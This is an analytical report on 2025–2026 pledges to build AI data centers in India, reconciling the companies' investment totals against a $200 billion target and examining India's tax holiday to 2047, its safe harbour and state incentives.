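In June 2026, the Indian brokerage ICICI Securities put the three companies' pledges at $80.5 billion. This is $13 billion more than the $67.5 billion in Roy's article, because Amazon pledged that much more in June. ANI's *India Rises as Global Data Centre Hub Amid US, Europe Capacity Crunch* (2026), a summary of the brokerage's report, lists $15 billion from Google, $17.5 billion from Microsoft and $48 billion from Amazon. Both totals are correct for their dates, but neither counts only data center spending.

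| Pledge | Full amount | Part for cloud, AI and related infrastructure | Period | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2025 | $15 billion | All, including cables and energy | 2026–2030 | 1 GW, by the state's figure |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | $17.5 billion | Not separated from training and operations | 2026–2029 | Not stated |
| Amazon, December 2025 | $35 billion | About $8 billion | To 2030 | Not stated |
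| Amazon, June 2026 | $13 billion | All | To 2030 | Not stated |
| Total | $80.5 billion | At most about $53.5 billion | | |

ANI described the full $80.5 billion as money for "AI-focused data centre infrastructure", but Amazon intends $27 billion of it for its other businesses. The remaining $53.5 billion is an upper limit on the AI data center investment, because it includes all of Microsoft's pledge. Adding Microsoft's earlier $3 billion would raise the limit to $56.5 billion, but the company has probably spent some of that $3 billion already.

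Spread evenly over their terms, the pledges come to about $3 billion a year from Google, $4.4 billion from Microsoft and $4.2 billion from Amazon's cloud business. Together that is up to $11.6 billion a year, almost four times what the whole industry invested in India annually between 2020 and 2024, but less than half of the $25 billion a year that India would need to reach $200 billion in eight years.

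Other foreign AI companies have shown interest, but there is less evidence that they have firm plans. NiftyTrader's *Google Breaks Ground on $15bn Vizag AI Hub, Its Largest Outside US* reported that OpenAI was exploring a 1 GW data center in India in April 2026. Because OpenAI was only exploring the project, it would be premature to add it to any total. The same article reported that Meta expects to land an undersea cable, Waterworth, at Visakhapatnam, which would improve the city's connections but not add computing capacity.

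### Why the companies chose India

All three companies point to demand within India. Jassy cited strong growth in Amazon's shopping, AI and cloud businesses there. In *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026), Smith said that consumers, businesses and the government were all using more AI. The Visakhapatnam hub will run Google's own services, including Search, Maps, YouTube and the Gemini AI assistant, and work for outside cloud customers. Servers closer to users can respond faster, and Smith mentioned less buffering on YouTube as one benefit.

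This can be consistent with Sen's view that weak demand at home has held back Indian data centers, because Sen was writing about demand for computing that customers pay for. Google also needs computers for its free, ad-supported services, which a huge number of people in India use. DW cited a projection that the country would have more than 900 million internet users by the end of 2025. Amazon and Microsoft depend more on Indian companies and public bodies buying cloud services.

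Global capability centers are a growing group of corporate customers. In these offices, Indian staff do software, finance and research work for multinational companies. India has 2,117 of them, according to the ICICI Securities report. Nearly half of the new ones make AI central to their work from the start, according to the report, and they need racks drawing 20 to 50 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 8 in the past. Many older data centers can't cool such racks, so this demand favors new buildings.

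Data rules give companies another reason to build locally. A bank that has to keep certain records in India can't store them on a cheaper server in Singapore. In its December announcement, Microsoft offered Indian customers "sovereign" cloud services, which give them more control over where their data stays and who can access it. It also planned to process requests to its Copilot AI assistant within India by the end of 2025, partly for customers in government, finance and health care.

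Undersea cables matter more for serving customers abroad, and they are central to Google's plan. A gateway at Visakhapatnam would give traffic another route if a cable failed at Mumbai or Chennai. According to Deshmukh, Google plans direct links from the hub to Singapore, Australia, West Asia and Europe, with onward connections to the United States. ICICI Securities expects the number of cable systems serving India to rise from 18 to more than 25. Better links would let the companies serve foreign customers from Indian data centers. The tax holiday rewards that business, but all of these pledges except Amazon's extra $13 billion came before the holiday.

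Sites are also getting harder to find elsewhere. ICICI Securities describes "severe structural bottlenecks" in Europe, North America and parts of Asia, and ranks India among the least constrained markets. A Finnish authority recently ordered Google to stop work on two data center sites until the company completed environmental assessments, New Vision reported. In the United States, opponents of data centers held 142 protests in 42 states in July 2026, according to AsiaOne.

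ICICI Securities cites 10.5 GW of projects to support its view of India, but developers are still assembling land for them. That is more than six times India's operating capacity at the start of the year, and the sites will also need grid connections. The brokerage warns in the same report that these have become harder to get on time, and that a 50 MW connection takes three to five years in some markets. As a stockbroker, it also benefits when investors are enthusiastic about Indian companies.

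Independent analysts agree that India is cheap and quick, but give less flattering reasons. Divij Joshi of the London think tank ODI Global suggested that few environmental regulations and a willingness to hand over land quickly may attract companies more than the tax break does (Krishnan, 2026, *India woos global tech, bets big on AI data centers*). Jyoti Panday of the Internet Governance Project, a research group, listed cheaper electricity, centralized decision-making and limited local resistance.

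Panday's last point was already less true by August, because Google's project in Visakhapatnam had drawn street protests, one case in the state's high court and three in India's environmental court.

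## What Indian companies and data center builders have promised

Reliance Industries, the Adani Group and AirTrunk pledged about $240 billion for Indian data centers and related power supply between February and June 2026. Reliance and Adani are two of India's largest conglomerates, and AirTrunk builds data centers across the Asia-Pacific region and the Middle East. Their pledges are three times those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and exceed the $200 billion target on their own. But Adani's pledge runs to 2035, Reliance's includes renewable power, and some of the money is for buildings that the American companies may also have counted. After rough corrections for these problems, the six companies' pledges total about $187 billion by the end of 2030.

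### Landlords and tenants

In a leased data center, the landlord, or developer, invests in the land, building, power supply and cooling, and the tenant invests in the computers. At JLL's prices, a landlord that announces a data center is paying for only about a fifth of it.

Reliance made this kind of arrangement with Meta on June 10, 2026, agreeing to build a 168 MW data center within two years in Jamnagar, on the coast of the western state of Gujarat, according to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026). Reliance will also run the site and supply its renewable power and network connections, and Meta will lease capacity there.

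Reliance executive V. Srikanth described the same split to analysts on October 30. According to Reliance Industries' *Webcast & Transcript* (2026), he said a hyperscaler, presumably Meta, pays for the GPUs in one project, and Reliance pays for the building, electricity and telecom links. At JLL's average prices, Reliance would spend about $0.8 billion on the 168 MW site and Meta about $3.4 billion on computers.

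Some companies play both roles. Reliance is also building data centers in Jamnagar for its own AI business, and it has to buy the GPUs for them itself.

### Reliance's ₹10 lakh crore

Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, made the largest pledge at the AI summit on February 19. He promised ₹10 lakh crore (₹10 trillion) over seven years, The Core's *Reliance Commits Rs 10 Lakh Crore To Build AI Data Centres* (2026) reported. That was about $110 billion at the time, but the rupee has since fallen, and it is worth about $105 billion at the exchange rate Reliance used in its June accounts.

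Reliance has not said how much of its $110 billion pledge is for data centers. In February, the pledge covered computing, data centers and renewable power, including 10 GW of the company's own green power, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ambani Vows $110 Billion to Build AI Infrastructure in India* (2026). By June, in a post that ssmb.in (2026) quoted, Reliance was calling the whole amount a commitment to "multi-gigawatt-scale AI-ready data centres". The company probably still counts the solar farms in the total, since it plans to run Jamnagar on its own solar power.

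Progress has been slower than Ambani promised. In February he said that more than 120 MW would start operating in the second half of 2026. On June 19 he again told shareholders that Reliance would commission the first 120 MW in Jamnagar by the end of the year, according to FinTech BizNews' *Reliance Intelligence Building AI Services In 22 Indian Languages* (2026). In October, however, Srikanth said that 44 MW would be ready in four to six months, or between late February and the end of April 2027. Another 120 MW was still being planned and would "take some time".

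Reliance's known projects come to about $16 billion, or 15% of its $110 billion pledge. The 44 MW and 120 MW sites would cost about $4.1 billion at JLL's price per megawatt, including computers, and the Meta building adds $0.8 billion. Reliance has also proposed an AI data center and cable landing station in Andhra Pradesh for ₹1.08 trillion (about $11.4 billion), according to Business Standard's *Adani firm gets approval for ₹1.04 trillion Odisha data centre park* (2026).

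Ambani presents the investment as a matter of national independence, saying India "cannot afford to rent intelligence". The Meta data center fits that aim poorly. It will serve Meta's global infrastructure, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). Reliance was also setting up a gigawatt-scale site in Jamnagar with Google Cloud, Outlook Money reported in October 2025. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, told Krishnan that without investment in research, people and Indian data, the country risked "mainly hosting infrastructure for global firms".

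### Adani's $100 billion

The Adani Group, which runs ports, airports and power plants, announced its pledge two days before Reliance. *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), a filing by Adani Enterprises to India's stock exchanges, sets out the group's pledge to invest $100 billion in data centers by 2035 and its target of 5 GW. The group also expected a further $150 billion of investment to follow in areas such as server manufacturing and cloud services, but that figure is a forecast and not part of the pledge.

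The filing lists another $55 billion for expanding the group's renewable power business. But the $100 billion may also include some energy projects, because the filing describes the 5 GW plan as a single system of power generation, transmission and computing.

The $100 billion is hard to explain as spending on buildings with power and cooling alone, since 5 GW of those would cost $25 billion at JLL's prices. Computers could account for the rest, and Adani promises to reserve some GPU capacity for Indian startups and researchers. But the filing lists servers under the additional $150 billion that the group expects on top of its pledge. Unless the group publishes a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how much of the $100 billion is for data centers in the usual sense.

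Adani's existing capacity is also unclear. The filing refers to an "existing 2 GW" data center business, but all of India had only about 1.6 GW in operation at the end of 2025, so the 2 GW must be mostly plans. Business Standard reported that in September 2026 the group's data center company, AdaniConneX, had one working site, in Chennai, and was building others in Mumbai, Pune and Hyderabad.

The group has prospective tenants. In its filing, Adani names Google as its partner in Visakhapatnam and Microsoft in Hyderabad and Pune, and mentions further campuses in Noida, near Delhi. It also plans a second data center for the Indian online retailer Flipkart. In July the business reported a 400 MW hyperscale order (ANI, *Adani Enterprises Q1 EBITDA Jumps 49% to Record Rs 5,642 Crore*, 2026), which is 8% of the 5 GW target.

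The newest large project is in the eastern state of Odisha. In September the state government approved an Adani subsidiary's plan for a 1 GW data center costing ₹1.04 trillion (about $11 billion) and set aside around 250 acres for it. Earlier that month, Adani and International Holding Company of Abu Dhabi had signed an agreement with the state for a ₹500 billion ($5.3 billion) AI data center. A source told Business Standard that the 1 GW plan was a standalone venture, but the Abu Dhabi company's role had not been officially settled.

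### Tata and AirTrunk

The Tata Group, an Indian conglomerate, has also pledged billions of dollars for AI infrastructure. Krishnan's article doesn't give a specific amount, so the totals below exclude this pledge.

AirTrunk intends to invest more than ₹3 lakh crore (about $30 billion) and develop 5 GW of data center capacity in India by 2030, The New Indian Express reported. Its backers are Blackstone, an American investment firm, and CPPIB, which invests the money of Canada's national pension plan. The plan works out to about $6 billion per gigawatt, in line with Crisil's price for data centers without computers, so AirTrunk very probably expects its tenants to supply the servers.

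The timetable is less believable than the budget. The planned 5 GW is three times India's total capacity at the end of 2025, and most of the roughly 6 GW that Crisil expects all companies to add by March 2030. Prime Minister Modi announced the plan in June after meeting AirTrunk's chief executive, Robin Khuda, but he did not name any sites or tenants in his post.

### Counting the same building twice

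An investment total can count the same site more than once, as Google's hub in Visakhapatnam shows. Google pledged $15 billion for the hub, and Adani, which is building it, includes the same campus in its own $100 billion plan. IANS's *India among frontrunners in global race for AI data centres* (2026) listed the two pledges side by side. Business Standard described the $15 billion project as one that Adani had unveiled in partnership with Google.

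Adding the two pledges gives $115 billion, and the correct total depends on who pays for the buildings:

- If Google's $15 billion covers only its own computers, cables and energy projects, the pledges don't overlap and $115 billion is right.
- If Adani pays about $5 billion for 1 GW of buildings, and Google also counts their cost or the rent that repays it, the true total is $110 billion.
- If Adani counts the whole Google project as its own, the overlap is $15 billion and the true total is $100 billion.

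The middle case seems most likely, because Adani is doing the construction, but neither company has published the split. Microsoft's sites with Adani in Hyderabad and Pune raise the same problem, and there is even less information about their size.

Projects approved by state governments probably also overlap with the national pledges. Adani's $11 billion project in Odisha is probably part of its $100 billion pledge, and Reliance's $11.4 billion project in Andhra Pradesh is probably part of its $110 billion pledge. A list that includes both the national pledges and the state projects would therefore count about $22 billion twice.

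The totals leave out some spending. If AirTrunk filled 5 GW of buildings, its tenants would need about $100 billion of computers at JLL's price. Some of that could come from the hyperscalers' existing pledges, but most would be new money. The pledges counted here also exclude Meta's computers in Jamnagar.

### The total compared with $200 billion

The six companies' headline pledges add up to $320.5 billion, 60% more than the target. The table first removes money for other purposes and the likely overlap in Visakhapatnam, then counts only spending due by the end of 2030.

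| Pledge | Headline ($ billion) | For data centers, any date ($ billion) | For data centers, 2026–2030 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 110 | 82.5 | 58.9 |
| Adani | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| AirTrunk | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Google, Microsoft and Amazon | 80.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Overlap in Visakhapatnam | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Total | 320.5 | 261 | 187.4 |

The second column assumes that a quarter of Reliance's pledge is for power and that all of Adani's is for data centers, since the group announced $55 billion for renewables separately. It leaves out Amazon's $27 billion for its other businesses. The third column spreads Reliance's money evenly over seven years and Adani's over the ten years from 2026 to 2035.

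The 2030 total of $187 billion depends on these assumptions. It rises to $207 billion if none of Reliance's pledge is for power, and falls to $168 billion if half of it is. It falls to about $157 billion if AirTrunk rents all its buildings to the three hyperscalers and their pledges already include that rent.

The pledges could therefore bring India close to $200 billion by 2030 if every company spends all the money on time. Spread evenly, the corrected pledges come to a little under $40 billion a year, or less than $80 billion by Vaishnaw's two-year deadline, far short of the target. That annual rate is still about a fifth more than the $31 billion a year that JLL expects the whole industry to spend through 2029.

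### Who pays for the buildings

Reliance can pay for much of its pledge from its own earnings. It made a net profit of $10.1 billion in the financial year that ended in March 2026, and its credit ratings are two notches above the Indian government's, which helps it borrow cheaply. But the pledge, spread evenly, would require about ₹1.43 lakh crore a year, almost exactly what the group spent on capital projects across all its businesses in that financial year. Reliance would have to double its capital spending or cut back elsewhere.

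Reliance has some room for its AI pledge because its telecom company has nearly finished building its 5G network and is spending less. But Srikanth described the group's capital spending in October as almost flat compared with recent quarters, and the large increase that the pledge requires had not begun.

Adani relies more on outside investors. AdaniConneX is an equal joint venture between Adani Enterprises and EdgeConneX, a data center company owned by the Swedish investment firm EQT, so the partners can share the cost. In July, Adani Enterprises reported raising ₹15,000 crore (about $1.6 billion) by selling shares to institutional investors, though that money was for the company as a whole.

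Adani Enterprises plans to spend ₹35,000 crore to ₹40,000 crore (roughly $4 billion) a year for the next two years, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Adani Group* (2026). That budget has to cover airports and a plastics plant as well as 1.2 GW of data centers. Spread evenly, the $100 billion pledge would require $10 billion a year for data centers alone. Other Adani companies, EdgeConneX and lenders may supply part of the difference, and the Odisha project belongs to a separate group company, but most of the spending would still have to come after 2028.

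AirTrunk's owners invest on behalf of others. Pension funds like data centers because a long lease to a large technology company brings in steady rent. Private equity funds such as Blackstone's usually aim to sell the business at a profit after some years.

Debt usually covers much of the remaining cost, and lenders want to see signed leases. In a hypothetical example, a developer that builds 1 GW for $5 billion and borrows 70% of that at 9% interest would owe $315 million a year in interest, even if it has no tenants. According to Crisil, more than half of India's planned capacity still lacks a long-term contract.

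### If tenants do not sign

A developer that can't find tenants can usually slow down before it has spent most of the money. Most of its budget goes to power and cooling equipment, much of which it can install one hall at a time as customers arrive. Reliance planned for this in 2025, when Ambani said its data centers would come "in phases aligned to India's growing needs", according to TelecomTV's *India's Reliance forms new AI subsidiary*. If demand is weak, companies can delay the later phases without cancelling a pledge.

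Reliance takes a larger risk at the sites where it buys its own GPUs, because idle chips quickly become outdated, while an empty hall keeps most of its value for years. The company hopes to sell AI services to businesses, governments and its 542 million telecom subscribers. That gives it more potential customers than any other Indian builder, but its promise to make AI much cheaper limits what it can charge them.

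AirTrunk and Adani depend more on a few large tenants, and those tenants have not pledged enough to fill the planned buildings. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon rented all their space and spent the entire $53.5 billion they have pledged on computers, they could equip about 2.7 GW at JLL's price. AirTrunk alone plans 5 GW by 2030, and Adani is aiming for 5 GW by 2035. To fill the rest, the builders will need much larger commitments from these three companies, or new tenants on the scale of Meta.

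## The tax holiday to 2047 and other incentives

Foreign companies can run services from Indian data centers without paying Indian income tax on much of the revenue they earn from them until March 31, 2047. This tax holiday is the central government's main tax incentive for data centers, and Vaishnaw said on budget day that it could bring up to $200 billion. The Indian companies that own or run the buildings still pay tax on their own profits. Parliament created the holiday in the Finance Act 2026, the law that puts the annual budget into effect. It dropped several of the holiday's conditions in August, so many accounts from earlier in the year are out of date.

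### Why foreign cloud companies feared Indian tax

India taxes foreign companies only on income from Indian sources. Its tax treaties generally narrow this to profits made through a "permanent establishment", which can be a fixed place of business or an agent who regularly concludes contracts for the company. An American cloud company that serves German customers from Virginia owes no Indian tax on that income. If it moved the same work to Mumbai, the tax authority could argue that the servers there were a fixed place of business and that some of the profit was taxable in India.

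*Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026) describes two Indian rulings that gave companies reason to worry. In 2007 a Delhi tax tribunal found that Galileo had a permanent establishment in India because it supplied and controlled computer terminals in travel agents' offices. In 2018 the Authority for Advance Rulings reached a similar conclusion about Mastercard's processing devices. An Indian subsidiary owned the devices, but the authority gave more weight to who controlled them and whether they did core, revenue-earning work. A cloud company that runs its business on rented Indian servers is in much the same position.

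Business Today reported that finance ministry officials described the danger as India taxing a company's global income. India was unlikely to tax all of it, because treaties normally let a country tax only the profit that belongs to the permanent establishment. But nobody could say in advance how much of a global cloud company's profit belonged to a data center in Mumbai. Himanshu Parekh, a tax partner at KPMG India, said the government wanted to prevent such disputes. The risk was greatest for large data centers serving customers abroad, the business India most wanted.

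PIB also presented the holiday as a response to foreign competition. It cited a 2025 order by the US president that offered large data centers faster permits, federal land, loans and grants.

### The conditions before and after August

The exemption, entry 13C in Schedule IV of the Income-tax Act 2025, covers income that arises in India, or that the law treats as arising there, "by way of procuring data centre services" from a qualifying facility. Those services include the use of land, buildings, power, cooling, servers, software and staff in India. The table compares the original and amended conditions, as given in TaxGuru's *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026 Proposes Key Changes* (2026).

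| Subject | Finance Act 2026 | After the August amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the foreign company | The central government had to name it in a notification | Dropped |
| Approval of the data center | Built under an approved scheme and notified by MeitY | Dropped |
| Who runs the data center | An Indian company that owns and operates it | An Indian company that operates it, as owner or tenant |
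| The foreign company's role | Must not own or operate any of the infrastructure or resources | Same |
| Sales to users in India | All through a reseller that is an Indian company | Same |
| Information for the tax authority | As the tax rules require | Same |
| Further conditions for the data center | None | Any that the tax rules add |
| Last day | March 31, 2047 | Same |

Parliament passed the amendment on August 10, and the president signed it a week later, according to Outlook Business (2026). The amendment applies retroactively from April 1, 2026, the first day of the holiday, so companies don't have to show that they had a notification in the first few months.

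The tax department said the information companies have to file would be enough to police the exemption, according to TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*. The trade association Nasscom, which had pushed for the change, argued that a cloud group may work through several companies and should not lose the exemption because an approval named the wrong one, according to IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026). It also feared that officials would use an approval scheme to impose unrelated demands about investment, capacity or where companies buy their equipment.

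The government also lost a way to bargain when it gave up approvals. The tax holiday doesn't require a minimum investment, new jobs or a new data center. A foreign company that rents a few servers in a ten-year-old building in Chennai can qualify on the same terms as one whose Indian subsidiary builds a gigawatt of capacity. The exemption therefore rewards the use of Indian data centers, and encourages construction only to the extent that the extra use requires new buildings.

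The fixed end date favors early projects. The holiday covers 21 tax years, but Google's hub in Visakhapatnam would get a little over 18 if it opens at the end of 2028. A data center that Adani finishes in 2035 could offer its foreign tenants only about 12 years.

### Sales to customers in India

Official accounts differ on whether a foreign company pays Indian tax on sales to Indian customers. PIB's February explainer says the reseller rule keeps domestic transactions "within the tax net". Under the original budget proposal, sales to Indian users through a reseller would be "taxed appropriately". Readers could easily conclude from this wording that the exemption covers only sales to customers abroad.

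Entry 13C of the statute exempts qualifying income that arises in India, including income from sales to Indian customers if all of those sales go through an Indian reseller. The Income Tax Department reads the entry the same way, stating in its budget FAQs that if a company meets the reseller condition, "there shall be no chargeability" on its income from those sales. The August amendment did not change this condition. India taxes the reseller's profit but exempts the foreign company's income from selling to the reseller.

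An example in Taxmann's *[Analysis] Finance Bill 2026* (2026) shows which income India taxes. A Singapore cloud company rents servers and storage from an Indian data center for ₹700,000 a month (about $7,700). It sells a managed service, which includes that capacity, to an Indian reseller for ₹1.35 million (about $14,900), and the reseller charges an Indian customer ₹1.8 million (about $19,800). India taxes the data center's profit on its ₹700,000 and the reseller's profit, which is at most the ₹450,000 between its buying and selling prices. It exempts the Singapore company's ₹1.35 million.

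The reseller can be a subsidiary of the foreign company, as Taxmann notes, so the rule does not guarantee business to independent Indian firms. It does give the tax authority a company in India to tax. That company's tax depends on its margin, which a foreign parent has an interest in keeping low.

The exemption is less certain for companies that use data centers to run something other than a cloud service. Vasudevan and colleagues argue that a business reselling computing or storage can claim it for all its service income, but they doubt that it automatically covers the subscription income of a video service that keeps films on Indian servers. This matters a great deal to Google, which plans to run Search and YouTube from Visakhapatnam as well as cloud services.

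### The 15% safe harbour

The holiday gives foreign groups a reason to move profit out of their Indian subsidiaries. If a subsidiary runs the data center, India taxes its profit but exempts the parent's, so the group saves Indian tax whenever the subsidiary charges the parent less. Tax officers normally guard against this by comparing the charge with the price two unrelated companies would have agreed, but that price is often disputed.

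India's safe harbour lets companies avoid that argument. Under Rule 89, set out in the Income Tax Department's *Safe harbour for eligible international transactions* (2026), tax officers accept the declared price if the company validly opts in and meets the terms for its type of business. For data center services, operating profit must be at least 15% of operating expense, according to the rule's text as reproduced by Tax Heal, an Indian tax website.

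Suppose running a data center costs an Indian subsidiary $400 million a year, including electricity, staff and equipment depreciation. The subsidiary adds 15% and bills its foreign parent $460 million. Ignoring any deductible loan interest, it pays Indian tax on the $60 million difference. At the rate of about 25% that many large Indian companies pay, the tax is about $15 million.

The parent sells the computing to customers for, say, $1 billion. After paying its subsidiary $460 million and spending $200 million on software, sales and other costs, it has a profit of $340 million. If the parent meets the conditions, India taxes none of this profit, though the parent's home country may. India therefore taxes only the subsidiary's $60 million of the group's $400 million profit.

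India's share depends heavily on who owns the computers. At JLL's prices, the computers for 1 GW cost $20 billion, or $4 billion a year if they last five years. A 15% margin on that is $600 million of profit a year. The building, power and cooling cost $5 billion, or $250 million a year over 20 years, and the same margin on that is less than $40 million. The Indian treasury therefore gains far more from a rule that puts the computers in an Indian company's accounts than from the buildings.

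The 15% margin is less permanent than the tax holiday. According to Mondaq, the draft rules set safe harbours for three-year blocks, starting with the 2026–27 tax year, and let them continue unless the government changes them. The draft also excluded "data hosting services", which could lead to disputes over what a particular subsidiary does. KPMG's *India* (2026) reported that the final rules kept the main features of the draft on transfer pricing.

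Companies do not have to use the safe harbour. A company that considers 15% too high can defend a lower margin or negotiate an advance pricing agreement, in which the tax authority fixes the pricing in advance for several years. An independent Indian data center needs neither, because it negotiates its prices with an unrelated customer.

### Which companies' arrangements qualify

The hardest condition for cloud companies to meet is that the foreign company must not own or operate any of the data center's infrastructure or resources. Taxmann argues that this rules out ordinary colocation, in which a customer brings its own servers to a rented hall. The legal definition of data center services includes servers, so on that reading a foreign company that owns the servers would own part of the facility.

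| Arrangement | Owner of the servers | Likely result for the foreign company |
|---|---|---|
| Its Indian subsidiary owns and runs the whole data center | Indian subsidiary | Qualifies |
| Its Indian subsidiary leases a building and fills it with servers | Indian subsidiary | Qualifies after the August change |
| An independent Indian company rents out complete computing capacity | Independent Indian company | Qualifies |
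| The foreign company puts its own servers in a rented hall | Foreign company | Probably does not qualify |

Finance ministry officials confirmed in February that a foreign company gets the same tax treatment whether the data center belongs to its subsidiary or to an outside firm. Amazon and Microsoft, which build their own data centers, could therefore use the holiday at their existing Indian sites, provided Indian subsidiaries own and run everything inside them.

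The August change matters most for leased buildings. Under the original wording, an Indian company had to own and operate the data center. If Adani owned a building in Visakhapatnam and Google's subsidiary Raiden Infotech ran the servers inside, it was unclear whether the site met this requirement. Now Raiden could lease the building, own the servers and sell computing to Google in the United States. AirTrunk's future tenants could do the same. Without the amendment, the holiday might have excluded much of the leased capacity that Indian developers plan to build.

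Reliance's deal with Meta in Jamnagar may not qualify for the tax holiday. The arrangement could pass the ownership test if an Indian subsidiary of Meta buys the GPUs for the leased site, but it probably fails if the American parent buys them. Even with the right owner, Meta would face the question Vasudevan and colleagues raise about income other than cloud sales, because it earns most of its money from advertising. Reliance's own GPUs are a simpler case, since a foreign company could rent them without owning any equipment in India.

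It is easier to arrange for an Indian company to own a data center than to operate it. Cloud companies manage their servers closely from abroad, with their own software and engineers, and the law does not define "operate". In Taxmann's example, the foreign company only manages its virtual machines through software, and the Indian company runs all the physical equipment. Dani, Chowdhury and Kapoor (2026), in *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, warn that a foreign company with significant control or supervision over the servers could have a permanent establishment and might lose the exemption too. This is close to the problem in the Mastercard ruling, and the August amendment did not solve it.

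Dani and colleagues describe two other ways a foreign company could become taxable. The reseller may do more than resell, for example by regularly concluding contracts on the foreign company's behalf. The foreign company may also lend its employees to the reseller, which could itself create a taxable presence. Most large companies can avoid both with careful contracts, but they will need lawyers to do so, even though the government presented the measure as a source of certainty.

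### What the government had issued by late 2026

The safe harbour is in the Income-tax Rules, which the Central Board of Direct Taxes, the body that runs the income tax, published on March 20, 2026. The rules took effect on April 1. The amending Act was published in the official gazette on August 17, and the department's published explanation of it remained consistent with the final text, according to Orbitax's *India Introduces Several Amendments to Income-Tax Act to Foster Economic Growth* (2026).

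In early December, the government appeared not to have specified yet in what form companies must report information to claim the exemption, or what further conditions, if any, a data center must meet. The conditions could matter more, because the government could use them to bring back some of the demands that Nasscom opposed, such as a minimum size, or it could leave the law nearly as open as it is now.

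### Infrastructure status, approvals and manufacturing

In 2022 the finance ministry added data centers with at least 5 MW of IT capacity to its list of infrastructure sectors, alongside roads and power lines. Infrastructure status includes no direct payment, but it gives developers access to lenders that specialize in infrastructure and makes it easier to borrow for long periods. For a developer that borrows $3.5 billion to build 1 GW, an interest rate one percentage point lower would save $35 million a year.

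The status may also help developers sell finished buildings to investment trusts, which pool investors' money to buy income-producing assets. The August Act restored a tax exemption on dividends that these trusts pass on from the companies they own. In exchange, it raised the surcharge on those companies' income tax from 10% to 25% (Joseph, 2026, *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*), so the gain for data center investors may be modest.

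The central government has done less to speed up construction. Dropping the two notifications simplified the tax exemption, but developers still need as many as 30 clearances to build a data center. MeitY's 2020 draft policy had proposed simplifying these clearances.

Other tax measures support the manufacture of servers. Foreign companies that provide equipment to Indian contract manufacturers of electronics now pay no tax on income from it until the 2040–41 tax year, ten years longer than in the Finance Act, and eligible products include servers. Since October 1, foreign companies have also been exempt until 2041 from tax on income connected with storing components in customs-bonded warehouses, where goods stay before import duty is due. A separate program supports makers of electronic components, and the budget increased its funding from about ₹22,000 crore to ₹40,000 crore (about $4.4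 billion). Google's planned rack assembly plant in Visakhapatnam might benefit from the tax measures if an Indian contract manufacturer runs it in a bonded warehouse.

### State packages

State governments offer money more directly. Andhra Pradesh promised Google's Raiden Infotech incentives of about ₹22,000 crore (roughly $2.5 billion), The Week reported in 2025. That is a quarter of the ₹87,520 crore that the state expects the data centers to cost. State packages usually combine discounted land with refunds of state taxes and relief from electricity duty, so much of the value reaches the company over many years and depends on whether it builds.

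The package is large by the standards of Indian data centers, equal to about half of JLL's estimated cost for 1 GW of buildings, power and cooling. It would be a smaller share if the cost included the computers. If states paid the same amount for each of the 8 GW that $200 billion would buy, the total would be $20 billion.

A state gets back only part of the tax a successful data center pays, because income tax goes to the central government, which shares some of it with all the states. Andhra Pradesh would therefore pay for its incentives itself but share the income tax from Google's Indian subsidiary with the rest of the country. The state might also gain construction work, suppliers and other companies drawn by the undersea cables, but these are harder to predict than the refunds.

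Competition between states adds to the cost. Once a company has decided to build in India, a larger offer from one state may only move the project from another. A state package increases total investment in India when it persuades a company to choose India over Malaysia or Vietnam, but outsiders can rarely tell which of these happened. MeitY lets private companies choose sites, which does nothing to limit the bidding between states. Several disputes over data centers also concern land that states granted to projects.

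### Objections to the holiday

Cloud providers resident in India can't claim the exemption, according to the Income Tax Department's FAQs, and they have no equivalent. In the earlier example, the foreign group made a $400 million profit and paid Indian tax on $60 million of it. An Indian company with the same costs and sales would pay tax on the full $400 million. At a 25% rate, its tax would be about $100 million instead of $15 million.

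Indian providers' actual disadvantage is smaller, because the foreign parent usually owes tax at home. They are still at a disadvantage when the home country taxes the profit lightly, both in India and abroad. For example, an Indian provider competing for an Indian bank's business pays Indian tax on its whole profit from the contract, while its foreign rival's share of the profit is exempt.

The Bharath Digital Infrastructure Association, which represents local data center operators, objected to the budget's use of the word "reseller" for Indian businesses. Its members presumably feared that foreign companies would own the technology and Indian ones would sell it for a commission. Finance ministry officials replied that the rules treat independent data centers and foreign companies' subsidiaries equally, and that local operators could now sell to global cloud companies without creating a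 tax risk for them. This reply addresses the concerns of companies that rent out data centers, but not of those that sell cloud services. Reliance plans to do both, so the rules help its rental business but put its cloud business at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

Critics can also object that India is giving up revenue for 21 years. The government has treated the measure mainly as a way to resolve uncertainty about tax, and this view has some merit. If fear of tax kept foreign companies from serving the world from India, there was little revenue from that business to lose. Even on Indian sales, a treaty would often have protected a foreign company with no permanent establishment from tax, as it would have protected the Singapore company in Taxmann's example.

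The exemption costs India more if it succeeds in attracting large foreign-run hubs, because India gives up a plausible claim to tax a share of their very large profits. Part of the benefit may not reach the companies, since many countries give credit for tax paid abroad and would collect more when India collects less. The financial memorandum to the August bill projected no additional government spending but did not estimate the lost tax.

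### Evidence that the holiday changed decisions

The hyperscalers made their 2025 pledges before the finance minister proposed the tax holiday in February 2026, so the holiday can't have led to the pledges. The companies may have asked for it or expected it, but they committed publicly without it.

In June, Amazon pledged an additional $13 billion and AirTrunk pledged $30 billion. These add up to $43 billion, so the $50 billion or more that JLL credited to the tax holiday is plausible as a total for foreign pledges made after the budget. The figure is less reliable as a measure of the holiday's effect, because Amazon's chief executive attributed the company's extra investment to growth in its Indian business.

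Both companies also made their announcements before August, while the law still required notifications and did not clearly allow leased data centers, so a careful investor would have given the tax holiday less weight then than now.

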